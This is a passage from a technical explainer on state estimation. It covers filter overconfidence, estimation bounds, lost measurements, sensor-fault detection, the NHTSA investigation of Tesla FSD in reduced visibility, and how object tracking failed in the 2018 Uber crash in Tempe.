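In these filters the covariance does depend on the data, since the approximation changes with the estimate, but this doesn't make it reliable. The best-known failure is in simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a robot maps landmarks while working out its own position among them. *Affine EKF* (2024) recounts that Julier and Uhlmann found that the extended Kalman filter always understates its covariance in the two-dimensional version of this problem, even when the vehicle is standing still. Bailey and colleagues later confirmed the problem in simulations and found that more accurate approximations, including unscented filters, could not fundamentally prevent it.

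The cause is again observability. Rotating the robot and its entire map together changes none of the readings, but the linear approximation of that rotation depends on where the filter places the landmarks. Rotating by a small angle δ moves a landmark at (10, 0) by (0, 10δ) and one at (10, 0.5) by (−0.5δ, 10δ). Each time a landmark's estimated position changes, the filter therefore treats a slightly different direction as unobservable. The combined readings then appear to rule out every rotation, and the reported uncertainty about heading shrinks without any real evidence. *A Transformation-based Consistent Estimation Framework* (2025) cites proofs that the filter has fewer unobservable directions than the real system, and *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) shows both extended and unscented filters gaining this false information in simulation.

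One remedy is to redefine the error so that the unobservable direction no longer depends on the estimate. *Exploiting Symmetries* shows that this can work when the unobservable direction comes from a symmetry, as it does with rotation. Another remedy is to make the filter respond less to each measurement. *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026) proves that, for noise-free measurements that are quadratic in the state, this does no worse, and usually does better, once the filter underestimates its prediction error by enough.

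A particle filter represents the belief as a large set of possible states, called particles. It moves each particle according to the dynamics with a random disturbance, weights it by how likely the new measurement would be in that state, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights. It does not need linear functions or Gaussian noise. It can also represent separate possibilities, with some particles placing the pedestrian at the front of the van and others at the rear.

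Particle filters fail when too few particles lie near the true state. Suppose a measurement rules out nine-tenths of the range of each state variable. A tenth of the particles remain plausible with one variable, but only one in 10,000 does with the four variables at the crossing, so a filter with 1,000 particles will probably have no plausible ones left. Repeated resampling can also eliminate the particles for one hypothesis by chance, making the filter's estimate more certain than the measurements justify. The weights come from the assumed measurement model, so an understated noise variance makes a particle filter overconfident too.

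### The smallest possible error

Better algorithms can reduce the error only up to a point. For a fixed quantity θ, the Cramér–Rao bound limits how accurate an unbiased estimator can be. An estimator is unbiased if it is right on average whatever the value of θ. Let p(y|θ) be the probability density of the measurements, and let s be the derivative of log p(y|θ) with respect to θ. The mean of s is zero, and its variance J is the Fisher information, which is large when a small change in θ would noticeably change the measurements.

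The proof is short. An unbiased estimator θ̂ satisfies E[θ̂] = θ for every θ. Differentiating both sides shows that the covariance of θ̂ and s is 1. The square of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, so 1 ≤ Var(θ̂) × J, and therefore

Var(θ̂) ≥ 1/J

*Nonlinear Kalman Filter Using Cramer Rao Bound* (2022) gives the Cramér-Rao bound for estimating several quantities at once, where the Fisher information J is a matrix. For a single quantity measured by N independent Gaussian readings, each with variance R, J is N/R, so no unbiased estimate can have a variance below R/N. The plain average of the readings attains this bound.

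The bound applies only to unbiased estimators, which is a serious restriction. An estimator that always outputs 3 m, for example, is biased, but it has zero variance and is exactly right whenever the true value is 3 m. Van Trees gave a Bayesian form of the bound that averages over a probability distribution of states as well as over the measurements. *Skew-t Filter and Smoother with Improved Covariance Matrix Approximation* (2016) explains that, under mild conditions, this form applies to any state estimator, biased or not.

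For states that move, Tichavský and colleagues showed in 1998 how to update the Bayesian bound from one step to the next. With linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, the information follows the rule

J(k+1) = (A J(k)⁻¹ Aᵀ + Q)⁻¹ + Cᵀ R⁻¹ C

The first term is the old information, reduced by the disturbance, and the second comes from the new measurement. For the buoy, J settles at 1, since 1/(1 + 1) + 1/2 = 1. The smallest possible mean squared error is therefore 1 m², which the Kalman filter achieves. A neural network could not do better, however much training data it had.

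Waiting doesn't help either, because the buoy keeps moving and old measurements become less useful. A better sensor does help. Cutting its variance from 2 to 0.5 reduces the standard deviation for the buoy from 1 m to 0.61 m, a smaller improvement than for a stationary object, where the typical error would halve.

All these variances, gains and bounds depend on the model. In rough water, the true bound is 2.37 m², but an engineer who calculated it with the calm-water variance would get 1 m² and expect more accuracy from the sensor than any algorithm can achieve. The bound also depends on the shape of the noise. Gaussian noise has the least Fisher information of any noise with the same variance, so other shapes give a lower bound, which a nonlinear estimator may be able to approach.

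### Errors that frames share

The buoy filter assumes that each measurement has a fresh, independent error. Consecutive camera frames or laser scans often violate this assumption, because a misaligned sensor or an inaccurate map affects all of them in the same way. If every reading has error variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of N readings has variance

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

As N grows, the second part disappears and the first remains. Suppose a car measures the position of a stationary pedestrian with a standard deviation of 20 cm and a correlation of 0.25 between the errors in any two frames. If the errors were independent, averaging 100 frames would reduce the standard deviation to 2 cm. With the correlation, it falls only to about 10 cm, and even a million frames would not bring it below 10 cm. For Gaussian errors this limit is also the Cramér–Rao bound, so better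 processing of the same frames would not help without another source of information about the shared error.

When the correlation fades with time, averaging still helps, but slowly. Rønning, Saqib and Wąsowski (2026), in *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry*, give an example in which consecutive scans have a correlation of 0.99, so averaging 1,000 of them is only as good as averaging about six independent ones. *Posterior Cramer-Rao Bounds for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Filtering with Finitely Correlated Noise* (2014) extends the recursive bound to noise that stays correlated for a limited number of steps.

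Rønning and colleagues also tested four filters for lidar odometry, which track a vehicle's movement by matching each laser scan to a map built from earlier ones. They used 67 recorded tracks, 12 in surroundings with plenty of distinct shapes and 55 in difficult places such as tunnels. On the easy tracks, three of the four filters typically had errors of only 9 to 23 cm. But the covariances the filters calculated were between a hundred and ten million times too small, and the regions that should have contained the true position 90% of the time almost never did. In the worst case, in an urban tunnel, a filter's estimated error was on the order of centimetres while its actual error was on the order of kilometres.

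The reason is the same as for the buoy. These filters decide how much information to credit to a scan based on the number of matched points and a noise variance set in the configuration. A poor fit between the scan and the map changes the estimate but not the covariance. One filter matched about 5,700 points per scan and assigned each a variance of 0.001 m². Treating the points as independent gives a standard deviation of 0.7 mm along each axis, but the real accuracy on that track was about 6 cm.

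Rønning and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a random displacement shared by all the points in a scan, but at a realistic size it closed only a small part of the gap between the reported covariance and the real errors. They conclude that the missing uncertainty is in the map, where errors accumulate that the innovation cannot reveal because it only measures how a new scan differs from that map. To make the two match on this track, they would have had to count each scan as one or two independent points instead of 5,700. All four filters share a basic design, so the result may not extend to other kinds. GLIM, a program that estimates positions from a window of scans together, did much better, though its covariances were still about 30 times too small.

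Comparing two filters can reveal overconfidence even when the true position is unknown. Suppose one reports a variance of 1 mm² and the other 4 mm², and their estimates consistently differ by 2 cm. The squared difference is 400 mm², which is 80 times the combined variance. Unless their errors tend to go in opposite directions, at least one filter must be overconfident. Agreement proves much less, because any error the filters share cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

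When designers do not know how the errors in two estimates are correlated, they can combine the estimates using covariance intersection, which allows for any correlation. For two estimates that each have variance 1, this method gives a combined variance of 1, while a filter that assumed independence would give 0.5. The result looks less accurate, but it does not depend on the errors being independent.

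### Lost measurements

Sometimes a measurement doesn't arrive, for example because a wireless link fails. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues showed that the best filter then makes its prediction and skips the update. The error covariance therefore depends on which measurements arrived, though still not on their values.

The tilt of a balancing robot behaves roughly like a single quantity that is multiplied by a constant a at each step, with |a| > 1, plus a random disturbance. A controller can keep the robot upright, but it does not stop the estimation error from growing between measurements, because the filter already accounts for the controller's known inputs.

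Let β be the probability that a measurement arrives, independently at each step. The probability that the last j measurements all failed to arrive is (1 − β)ʲ, and by then the error variance has grown by a factor of roughly a²ʲ. The expected variance is a sum of products of these two factors, so it behaves like the sum of

[a² (1 − β)]ʲ

over all j. The sum is finite only if a²(1 − β) is below 1, which means

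β > 1 − 1/a²

If a is 2, the average error variance stays finite only if more than 75% of the measurements arrive. At 70%, a gap one measurement longer is 0.3 times as likely but makes the variance about four times larger. The product is 1.2, so long gaps dominate the average and it grows without limit. At 80%, the product is 0.8 and the average stays finite. These figures assume a filter that adjusts its gain after each gap. With the buoy's noise variances, a filter that kept the gain that is best when no measurements are lost would need about 79%.

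Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, prove that the same formula applies to most systems with several state variables if *a* is replaced by the eigenvalue of *A* with the largest magnitude. The threshold does not depend on the noise covariances, so a more precise sensor cannot compensate for a link that loses too many measurements.

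Some systems need a higher arrival rate. In one example, one variable doubles at each step, another doubles and changes sign, and the sensor measures only their sum. Two readings an even number of steps apart give the same combination of the variables, so the filter needs readings from both odd and even steps, and the threshold rises to 93.75%. This system passes the rank test for observability, which assumes that every reading arrives.

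The threshold also applies only to the average squared error. Censi (2009) points out in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* that the average absolute error stays finite whenever β is above 1 − 1/|a|. For a = 2 this is 50%, so at an arrival rate of 60% the average absolute error is finite while the average squared error is infinite. Censi therefore doubts that the system's behaviour changes fundamentally at the 75% threshold.

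Neither average is enough for a safety guarantee. With a = 2, an arrival rate of 80% and ten measurements a second, a gap of at least five lost measurements begins about once every six and a half minutes. By the fifth loss, the standard deviation of the error is at least 32 times its value before the gap, even though the long-run average is finite. Real losses also tend to cluster, as when a vehicle enters a tunnel, so long gaps are more common than the formula implies.

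For the pedestrian moving at a steady speed, the relevant eigenvalue is 1 and the threshold is zero. Any positive arrival rate keeps the expected squared error finite, but it may still be too large for safe braking. (A related result, the data-rate theorem, concerns how many bits a controller must receive to stabilise an unstable system.)

### Filters that learn

Since engineers rarely know the noise covariances or the exact dynamics, several recent filters learn part of the calculation from recorded data. An early design, KalmanNet, keeps the prediction and update steps but uses a neural network to compute the gain. It often estimates the state more accurately than a Kalman filter with a wrong model. However, as *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) notes, it does not supply an error covariance, so a controller that relies on its estimates has no basis for choosing a safety margin. Later designs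 also supply an error covariance.

Ko and Shafieezadeh keep the unscented Kalman filter's formulas but train one network to adjust the noise covariances and another to adjust the gain. The training rewards realistic covariances as well as accurate estimates. In their first test, the filters tracked a chaotic system using parameters of 8 and 25 instead of the true 10 and 28, but with correct noise covariances. The ordinary unscented filter's NEES was far outside the range for a consistent filter, which shows that wrong dynamics alone can make a filter badly overconfident. The learned filter's NEES stayed within or close to that range, and the filter halved the typical error from 2.67 to 1.34.

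The second test was an oscillating mass on a spring whose stiffness suddenly increased by 40 to 70%. The filters also used a process variance ten times too small and received occasional wild measurements. The learned filter was again the most accurate, with 30% less error than the unscented filter, but it remained moderately overconfident for much of the run. On recordings from 11 drone flights, with each test flight excluded from the training data, the learned filter reduced the average position error by 22%.

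Evidence from other learned filters is mixed. A French follow-up, also titled *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025), found that the filter's accuracy stayed close to that of the best possible Kalman filter when the measurement noise in the test differed from the noise in training, but its covariances did not always match the real errors. On road data, the learned filters in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* produced much more consistent covariances than conventional filters did, but their best position results in the NEES test were 77% on one dataset and 60% on the other.

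Training a filter therefore replaces the assumption that hand-set values of Q and R describe the noise with the assumption that future conditions will resemble the training recordings. The second assumption is often more realistic, particularly when nobody can write down the true dynamics, but training requires recordings in which the true state is known.

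## Detecting that the sensors are degraded or corrupted

A filter's error covariance is accurate only while the sensors behave as the model assumes, but real sensors get dirty, slip out of alignment, break or face into the sun. An agent therefore has to estimate the condition of its sensors as well as the state of its surroundings. Degradation detection, the system's check on whether its sensors still work well enough, is itself an estimate and often has to rely on readings from the sensors being checked.

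### Alarms from a single sensor

The simplest check raises an alarm when an innovation, the gap between a reading and the filter's prediction of it, is improbably large. For the drifting buoy, with one reading a second, the innovation has a standard deviation of 2 m. Suppose a fault suddenly adds 8 m to every reading. The alarm threshold determines both how likely the filter is to catch the fault at once and how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong:

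| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Chance of catching the fault on its first reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 22 seconds | 98% |
| 6 m | 6 minutes | 84% |
| 8 m | 4.4 hours | 50% |
| 10 m | 20 days | 16% |

The best threshold depends on how harmful false alarms and missed faults are, and on how often faults occur. If the sensor fails once a year, the 8 m threshold produces about 2,000 false alarms for every fault, and a crew would soon stop responding to alarms.

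A fault is easiest to detect at the first faulty reading, because the filter then starts moving its estimate towards the false position. With a gain of 0.5, the first reading moves the estimate 4 m, so the next innovation averages only 4 m and the one after that 2 m. At the 6 m threshold, the chance of an alarm falls from 84% to 16% and then to 2%. Many filters prevent this by discarding any reading that sets off the alarm, though this works only when the alarm goes off. But if the estimate is wrong and the sensor is right, such a filter may keep rejecting the readings that would correct the estimate.

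Slow faults are harder to detect. If the sensor's error grows by 0.2 m every second, the innovations average 0.4 m, a fifth of their standard deviation, but after a minute the estimate is nearly 12 m off. Adding up the innovations makes the drift more visible, but the sum takes almost four minutes to reach three standard deviations, and by then the error is about 45 m. Even then the engineer would not know that the sensor was at fault, because a steady current carrying the buoy at 0.2 m/s would produce the same innovations.

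### Comparing sensors

A second sensor on the same buoy removes that ambiguity. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the buoy's position, including any movement from currents and waves. If the two sensors have independent errors, each with variance 2 m², the difference averaged over ten readings has a standard deviation of 0.63 m. If one sensor drifts at 0.2 m/s, that average passes three standard deviations after about 14 seconds, when the faulty sensor is less than 3 m off.

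A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is faulty. If one puts the buoy at 40 m and the other at 52 m, either could be wrong. If a third sensor reads 41 m, the 52 m reading is the wrong one, provided that at most one of the three sensors is wrong.

The median is a good way to combine three such sensors. Suppose that a working sensor is always within 1 m of the truth. If one sensor is faulty, the median still lies between the two working sensors' readings or equals one of them, so it is also within 1 m of the truth, however large the faulty sensor's error is. In contrast, a single reading that is 30 m off can shift the average by 10 m.

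In *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014) generalised this to linear systems whose state the agent has to work out over time. They assumed noise-free readings and an attacker who can replace the readings of up to s sensors with any values. The attacker keeps to the same sensors throughout, but the agent does not know which ones. The agent can recover the state if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. Shoukry and Tabuada later called this property 2s-sparse observability.

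The number is 2s because an algorithm must distinguish two cases, each with a different set of s corrupted sensors. Suppose that removing 2s sensors leaves a set that cannot distinguish state x from state x′, and that the removed sensors are split into two groups of s, G and H. In the first case, the true state is x, and the attacker makes G report what it would report in x′. In the second, the true state is x′, and the attacker makes H report what it would report in x. In both cases, the readings from G fit x′, those from H fit x, and the rest fit both. No algorithm can tell the cases apart because they produce the same readings.

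Conversely, suppose every set of sensors that lacks at most 2s of them determines the state. If two states each fit the readings of all but s sensors, then both fit the readings of some set that lacks at most 2s sensors, so the two states must be the same.

To recover the position when up to s sensors are faulty, the system must stay observable after the removal of any 2s sensors. With one possible fault, two position sensors are too few because removing both leaves none, but three are enough. Detecting a fault is easier than correcting it, because the system only needs to stay observable after the removal of any s sensors. Two position sensors are therefore enough to detect one fault, and three are enough to detect two, though the agent can't tell from them which reading is right.

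How well a system copes with sensor faults depends on what each sensor measures as well as how many sensors there are. Suppose a car tracks a pedestrian with two position sensors and one speed sensor. If it loses both position sensors, it can't determine the pedestrian's position from speed alone. If it has all three but one position sensor reads 5 m too far to the left at every step, the car can detect that the two position sensors disagree, but the speed sensor can't show which is wrong, because a constant offset doesn't change the measured speed.

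The theorem covers malicious interference as well as faults, and such interference is practical. Researchers have made lidars detect nonexistent objects and miss real ones, and have fooled satellite positioning receivers with false signals and cameras with projected or printed patterns. An attacker who knows the filter can also introduce an error gradually, like the drifting sensor above, so that each innovation looks ordinary.

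### One cause for every sensor

Everything so far assumes a limit on how many sensors fail together. Three cameras facing the same way protect a car well against a cracked lens, but do little against fog or a low sun, which can impair all three at once. If all three miss the car ahead, their outputs agree, and comparing them raises no alarm. In the theorem's terms, s is 3 out of 3. The chance that all three miss the car ahead is also much higher than the product of their separate miss rates.

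Sensors that work on different physical principles are more useful for detecting degradation. Fog that hides a car from a camera has little effect on radar, so a strong radar return where the camera shows nothing is evidence that the camera may be degraded. This check can fail because some weather degrades several kinds of sensor at once.

A camera's images also contain some evidence of its condition. Glare saturates pixels, and fog lowers contrast and hides distant lane markings. Software can learn to recognise these signs from labelled examples, but its detection threshold must balance missed faults against false alarms, as the buoy's does. Detection is hardest when the nearby road looks normal and only the distant part, where the obstacle is, has faded.

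### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It developed a degradation detection system at the same time and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. FSD's failures in poor visibility have since led to a long investigation by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

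NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after Teslas using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The investigation opened on 17 October 2024 and at first covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

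NHTSA first described the problem as the system's failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed this to the degradation detection system, which allegedly fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. The change matters because FSD relies on the driver as its backup, and a driver can compensate for blinded cameras only if they know the cameras are blinded or happen to be watching the road closely. Fog that blinds the cameras also limits how far ahead the driver can see.

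NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage on 18 March, lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its visibility, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where warnings were missing or late. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

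A late alert can be almost as bad as none. At 30 m/s, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs 135 m to stop, so to avoid hitting a stationary car, the driver needs the alert at least 4.5 seconds before reaching it. If the alert comes only one second before, the driver will hit the car before touching the brake.

According to the same summary, the fatal crash took place on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed the required report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. It did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, or identify any possible effect on the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

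NHTSA upgraded the case the same day to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it examines a suspected defect in more technical depth. In its summary of that stage, NHTSA lists 3,203,754 vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related. It also extends its concern to the detection system "as originally deployed and later updated", so it does not treat the update as a proven fix.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The request asks how much time passes between the view first becoming obscured, the system recognising this, the alert, and FSD handing over control. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise. Tesla must supply counts of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms for two versions of the detection software, along with the thresholds each version uses. It must also describe any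 rise in missed detections caused by efforts to reduce unnecessary braking.

NHTSA has asked Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to overlook a real one.

The letter also quotes Tesla's advertising and public statements. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla has also said that FSD can drive in whiteouts. NHTSA asks whether these statements are accurate and whether they imply more capability than the system has. A driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road in fog, when FSD most needs supervision.

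NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone, and requests the messages, tests and technical reports behind it. The letter does not describe the document's contents.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the reduction of false alarms (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). On 5 December, an article labelled as AI-generated from the Chinese motoring channel 试驾备忘录, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), still described the investigation as under way. NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the case by then. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away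 from having to recall FSD*, the agency typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, then either closes the case or pushes for a recall. For this case, 18 months would end in September 2027.

### What NHTSA has found so far

NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect. It has found only that warnings were absent or came too late in the crashes it reviewed. In its March summaries, the agency said that the data "raise concerns", and in its July letter it still calls the failure of the detection system an "alleged defect". Electrek goes further, reporting that the agency found that the system fails to warn drivers.

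The agency also writes that the drivers may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for stepping in. It believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes in some periods, because the company said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently. The count of nine would then be too low, but this is not a finding that Tesla concealed anything.

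The nine crashes do not show how often the detection system works, because NHTSA learned of them only because they were crashes. A car that warned its driver in time in the same fog would probably not appear in the file. To estimate the miss rate, the agency would need to know how often FSD drove into such conditions and what happened each time. NHTSA has requested monthly mileage and counts of correct and missed detections, which would provide part of this information.

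The documents also don't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Radar might well have detected a vehicle hidden by dust or glare, but it gets weaker reflections from pedestrians, so it is less clear that radar would have helped in the fatal crash.

### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla's main argument against using radar alongside cameras is that the two can disagree. In April 2021, Musk asked in a post which one to believe when radar and vision conflict, and argued that Tesla should concentrate on vision because it is much more precise. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, gave examples in a talk that June. In one recording, the radar repeatedly lost and regained a car that was braking hard, and in another, the older system with radar slowed down for a bridge. Musk wrote in August 2025 that conflicts between sensors increase risk and that Tesla had turned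 off its cars' radars to make them safer.

When a camera and a radar disagree, the conflict shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. The two position sensors had the same problem. Removing the radar doesn't solve it, because a car with only cameras behaves like a car that has both sensors and follows the camera in every conflict, even in fog. A car with both could follow that policy by ignoring its radar, so the extra sensor cannot make the best possible policy worse.

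Adding a sensor can make a policy worse in practice. Tesla has argued, according to 试驾备忘录's summary, that radar lowers the system's effective signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose that a camera measures the distance to an object with an error variance of 1 m² and a radar with 9 m², independently. If engineers wrongly treat the two as equally accurate and average them, the variance is 2.5 m², more than double that of the camera alone. With the correct weights, nine-tenths for the camera and one-tenth for the radar, it is 0.9 m². On these numbers, leaving out the radar loses very little accuracy in clear weather and avoids a mistake that engineers could easily make.

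On an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a separate method for handling glare, "direct photon-counting", which uses the light levels recorded by the camera's sensor before other software turns them into an ordinary picture. According to NHTSA, Tesla said this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The method could plausibly recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not detail lost in saturated pixels. It helps much less in thick fog, which scatters light before it reaches the lens. The July letter includes a request for Tesla's test results and the versions of the software that use the method.

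The case for mixed sensors is strongest in the conditions under investigation. If fog raises the camera's error variance from 1 to 25 m² and leaves the radar's at 9 m², the correctly weighted combination has a variance of 6.6 m², about a quarter of the camera's. If the car keeps its clear-weather weights, the variance is 20 m² and most of the radar's benefit is lost. A car with radar therefore also has to detect that its cameras have degraded, but it has an independent measurement to check them against.

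## Tracking an object whose type is uncertain

A car can misjudge a person in the road even when all its sensors work. Its perception system has to work out what each object is as well as where it is, because pedestrians, cyclists and vans move differently. The software that follows objects over time is called a tracker, and its record of one object, including the current estimate, is called a track.

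A tracker estimates a discrete quantity, the class c, together with a continuous one, the motion x, which consists of the object's position and velocity. The belief about both is a product:

p(c, x | y) = p(c | y) p(x | c, y)

Here y stands for all the measurements so far, p(c | y) is the probability of each class, and p(x | c, y) is the belief about the object's motion if it belongs to class c. Suppose a new image makes a bicycle more likely than a car. That changes p(c | y), but the earlier measurements of the object's position still hold. A tracker that discards those positions because the label has changed loses most of its evidence about where the object is going. The software of an Uber test car did this in March 2018, in the seconds before the car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

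### Matching detections to tracks

A detector reports the objects in each frame separately, so the tracker has to match detections to tracks, a step called data association. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) covers the usual methods, starting with gating, which rules out any pairing whose innovation is improbably large. For a position in two dimensions, a limit of 9.2 on the normalised innovation squared keeps 99% of the correct pairings, provided the filter's covariance is right. If the covariance is too small, the gate will be too narrow and may reject detections of the tracked object.

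Several detections may pass the gate. Suppose two tracks predict pedestrians at 0 m and 1 m along a kerb, and the new detections are at 0.9 m and 2.5 m. Joining the closest pair first gives the second track an error of 0.1 m but leaves the first with an error of 2.5 m. Pairing tracks and detections in order gives errors of 0.9 m and 1.5 m. If the errors are Gaussian, this second pairing is more plausible, because its squared errors add up to 3.1 instead of 6.3. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best assignment for all tracks together.

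The best assignment of measurements to tracks can still be wrong. *State Estimation* (2026) describes joint probabilistic data association, which updates each track with a weighted sum of all the measurements that might belong to it. If a detection at 10 m has a 70% probability of belonging to a track and one at 12 m has a 30% probability, the track moves towards 10.6 m. Multiple-hypothesis tracking instead keeps both pairings and uses later measurements to choose between them, but it must keep deleting unlikely combinations to stop the list from growing.

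The class can also affect matching. Osterburg and colleagues' tracker matches detections to tracks in two stages, and the first takes the class into account. Any detection left unmatched can start a new track. In such a scheme, a wrong label may keep a detection from matching its own track. If the later stage doesn't correct the mistake, the object may continue under a new identity with no history.

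### Running several motion models

Many trackers choose a motion model based on the object's class. *DINO-CoDT* (2025), for example, assumes constant velocity for vehicles, and constant turn rate and acceleration for pedestrians and bicycles. A wrong label can therefore lead the tracker to use the wrong model and mispredict the object's motion.

An interacting multiple model filter avoids the choice by running several models in parallel. In the version that *IMM-MOT* (2025) uses, every model predicts the object's next state, and the tracker averages the predictions, weighted by the models' current probabilities. After it has found the matching detection, it updates the probability μᵢ of each model i:

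new μᵢ ∝ Λᵢ Σⱼ πⱼᵢ μⱼ

Λᵢ is the likelihood of the detection under model i, and πⱼᵢ is the assumed chance that an object switches from model j to model i in one step. The tracker then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an object in the next lane has a 90% probability of driving along the lane and a 10% probability of crossing the road. Every half-second, its measured position is 0.8 m to the side of the driving model's prediction and exactly where the crossing model predicted. If each model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 m and the chance of switching between the two motions is 5% per step, the probability of crossing rises to 55%, then 90%, then 98%. The tracker has identified the object's motion within a second and a half, though the object's type is still uncertain.

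In the standard algorithm, each filter also starts every step from a blend of all the filters' estimates. Without this blending, the tracker would need a separate filter for every possible sequence of models, or more than a million filters for two models over 20 steps.

### The crash in Tempe

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, the car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

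Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" that depended on its class. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. An object of class "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from their observed velocity if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

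NTSB reconstructed what the system recorded:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
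| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency.

The system reported no sensor fault during the trip, so a check on the sensors' condition would probably have found nothing wrong. The software had another flaw besides losing her positions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, her classification had stayed the same long enough for the software to have a little history, yet it predicted that she would travel along the lane. The goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles hardly allowed for one moving sideways.

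### What her positions could have predicted

The NTSB's measurements allow a rough extrapolation of the pedestrian's path. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 m from the kerb of the median. About 1.7 seconds later she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 m from the kerb, so she was walking at just under 1.8 m/s. At that speed she would be about 13 m from the kerb after another 3.9 seconds, when the car was due to arrive. That position is inside the car's lane, which ran from 10.2 m to 14.3 m from the kerb.

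By the same calculation, she would have entered the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the system first recorded her as partly in the car's path. The positions are approximate, but even if each had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the chance of her being in the lane when the car arrived would be about 87%. A tracker would also have had many more readings than these two, and it would not have needed to classify her as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle.

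Averaging the possibilities could have hidden the danger. Suppose the tracker had given a 30% probability to crossing and 70% to travelling along the left lane. In the averaged prediction, she drifts sideways at about 0.5 m/s and is still in the left lane when the car passes. Keeping the two hypotheses separate shows a 30% chance of a collision, which is ample reason to brake.

The system limited its braking to 7 m/s². At that rate, the car would need 27.6 m to stop from 44 mph (19.7 m/s), a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. To stop in time, it therefore had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact, assuming the brakes reached full strength at once.

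But the system also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. Reaching 7 m/s² therefore takes 1.4 seconds, during which the car travels 25 m and slows only to 14.8 m/s. It needs another 16 m to stop, about 41 m in total, so braking would have had to start at least 2.1 seconds before impact. A prediction from her positions at 3.9 seconds would have left 1.8 seconds to spare. The system recognised the emergency at 1.2 seconds, which was too late with or without the limit on braking build-up.

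NTSB calculates that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. The car could brake at 0.92 g, harder than its software allowed, and stopping at that rate takes 2.1 seconds. NTSB seems to have based its figure on that full stopping time. But a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed, so braking about 1.1 seconds before impact would have been enough if the brakes had acted instantly.

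### The one-second wait

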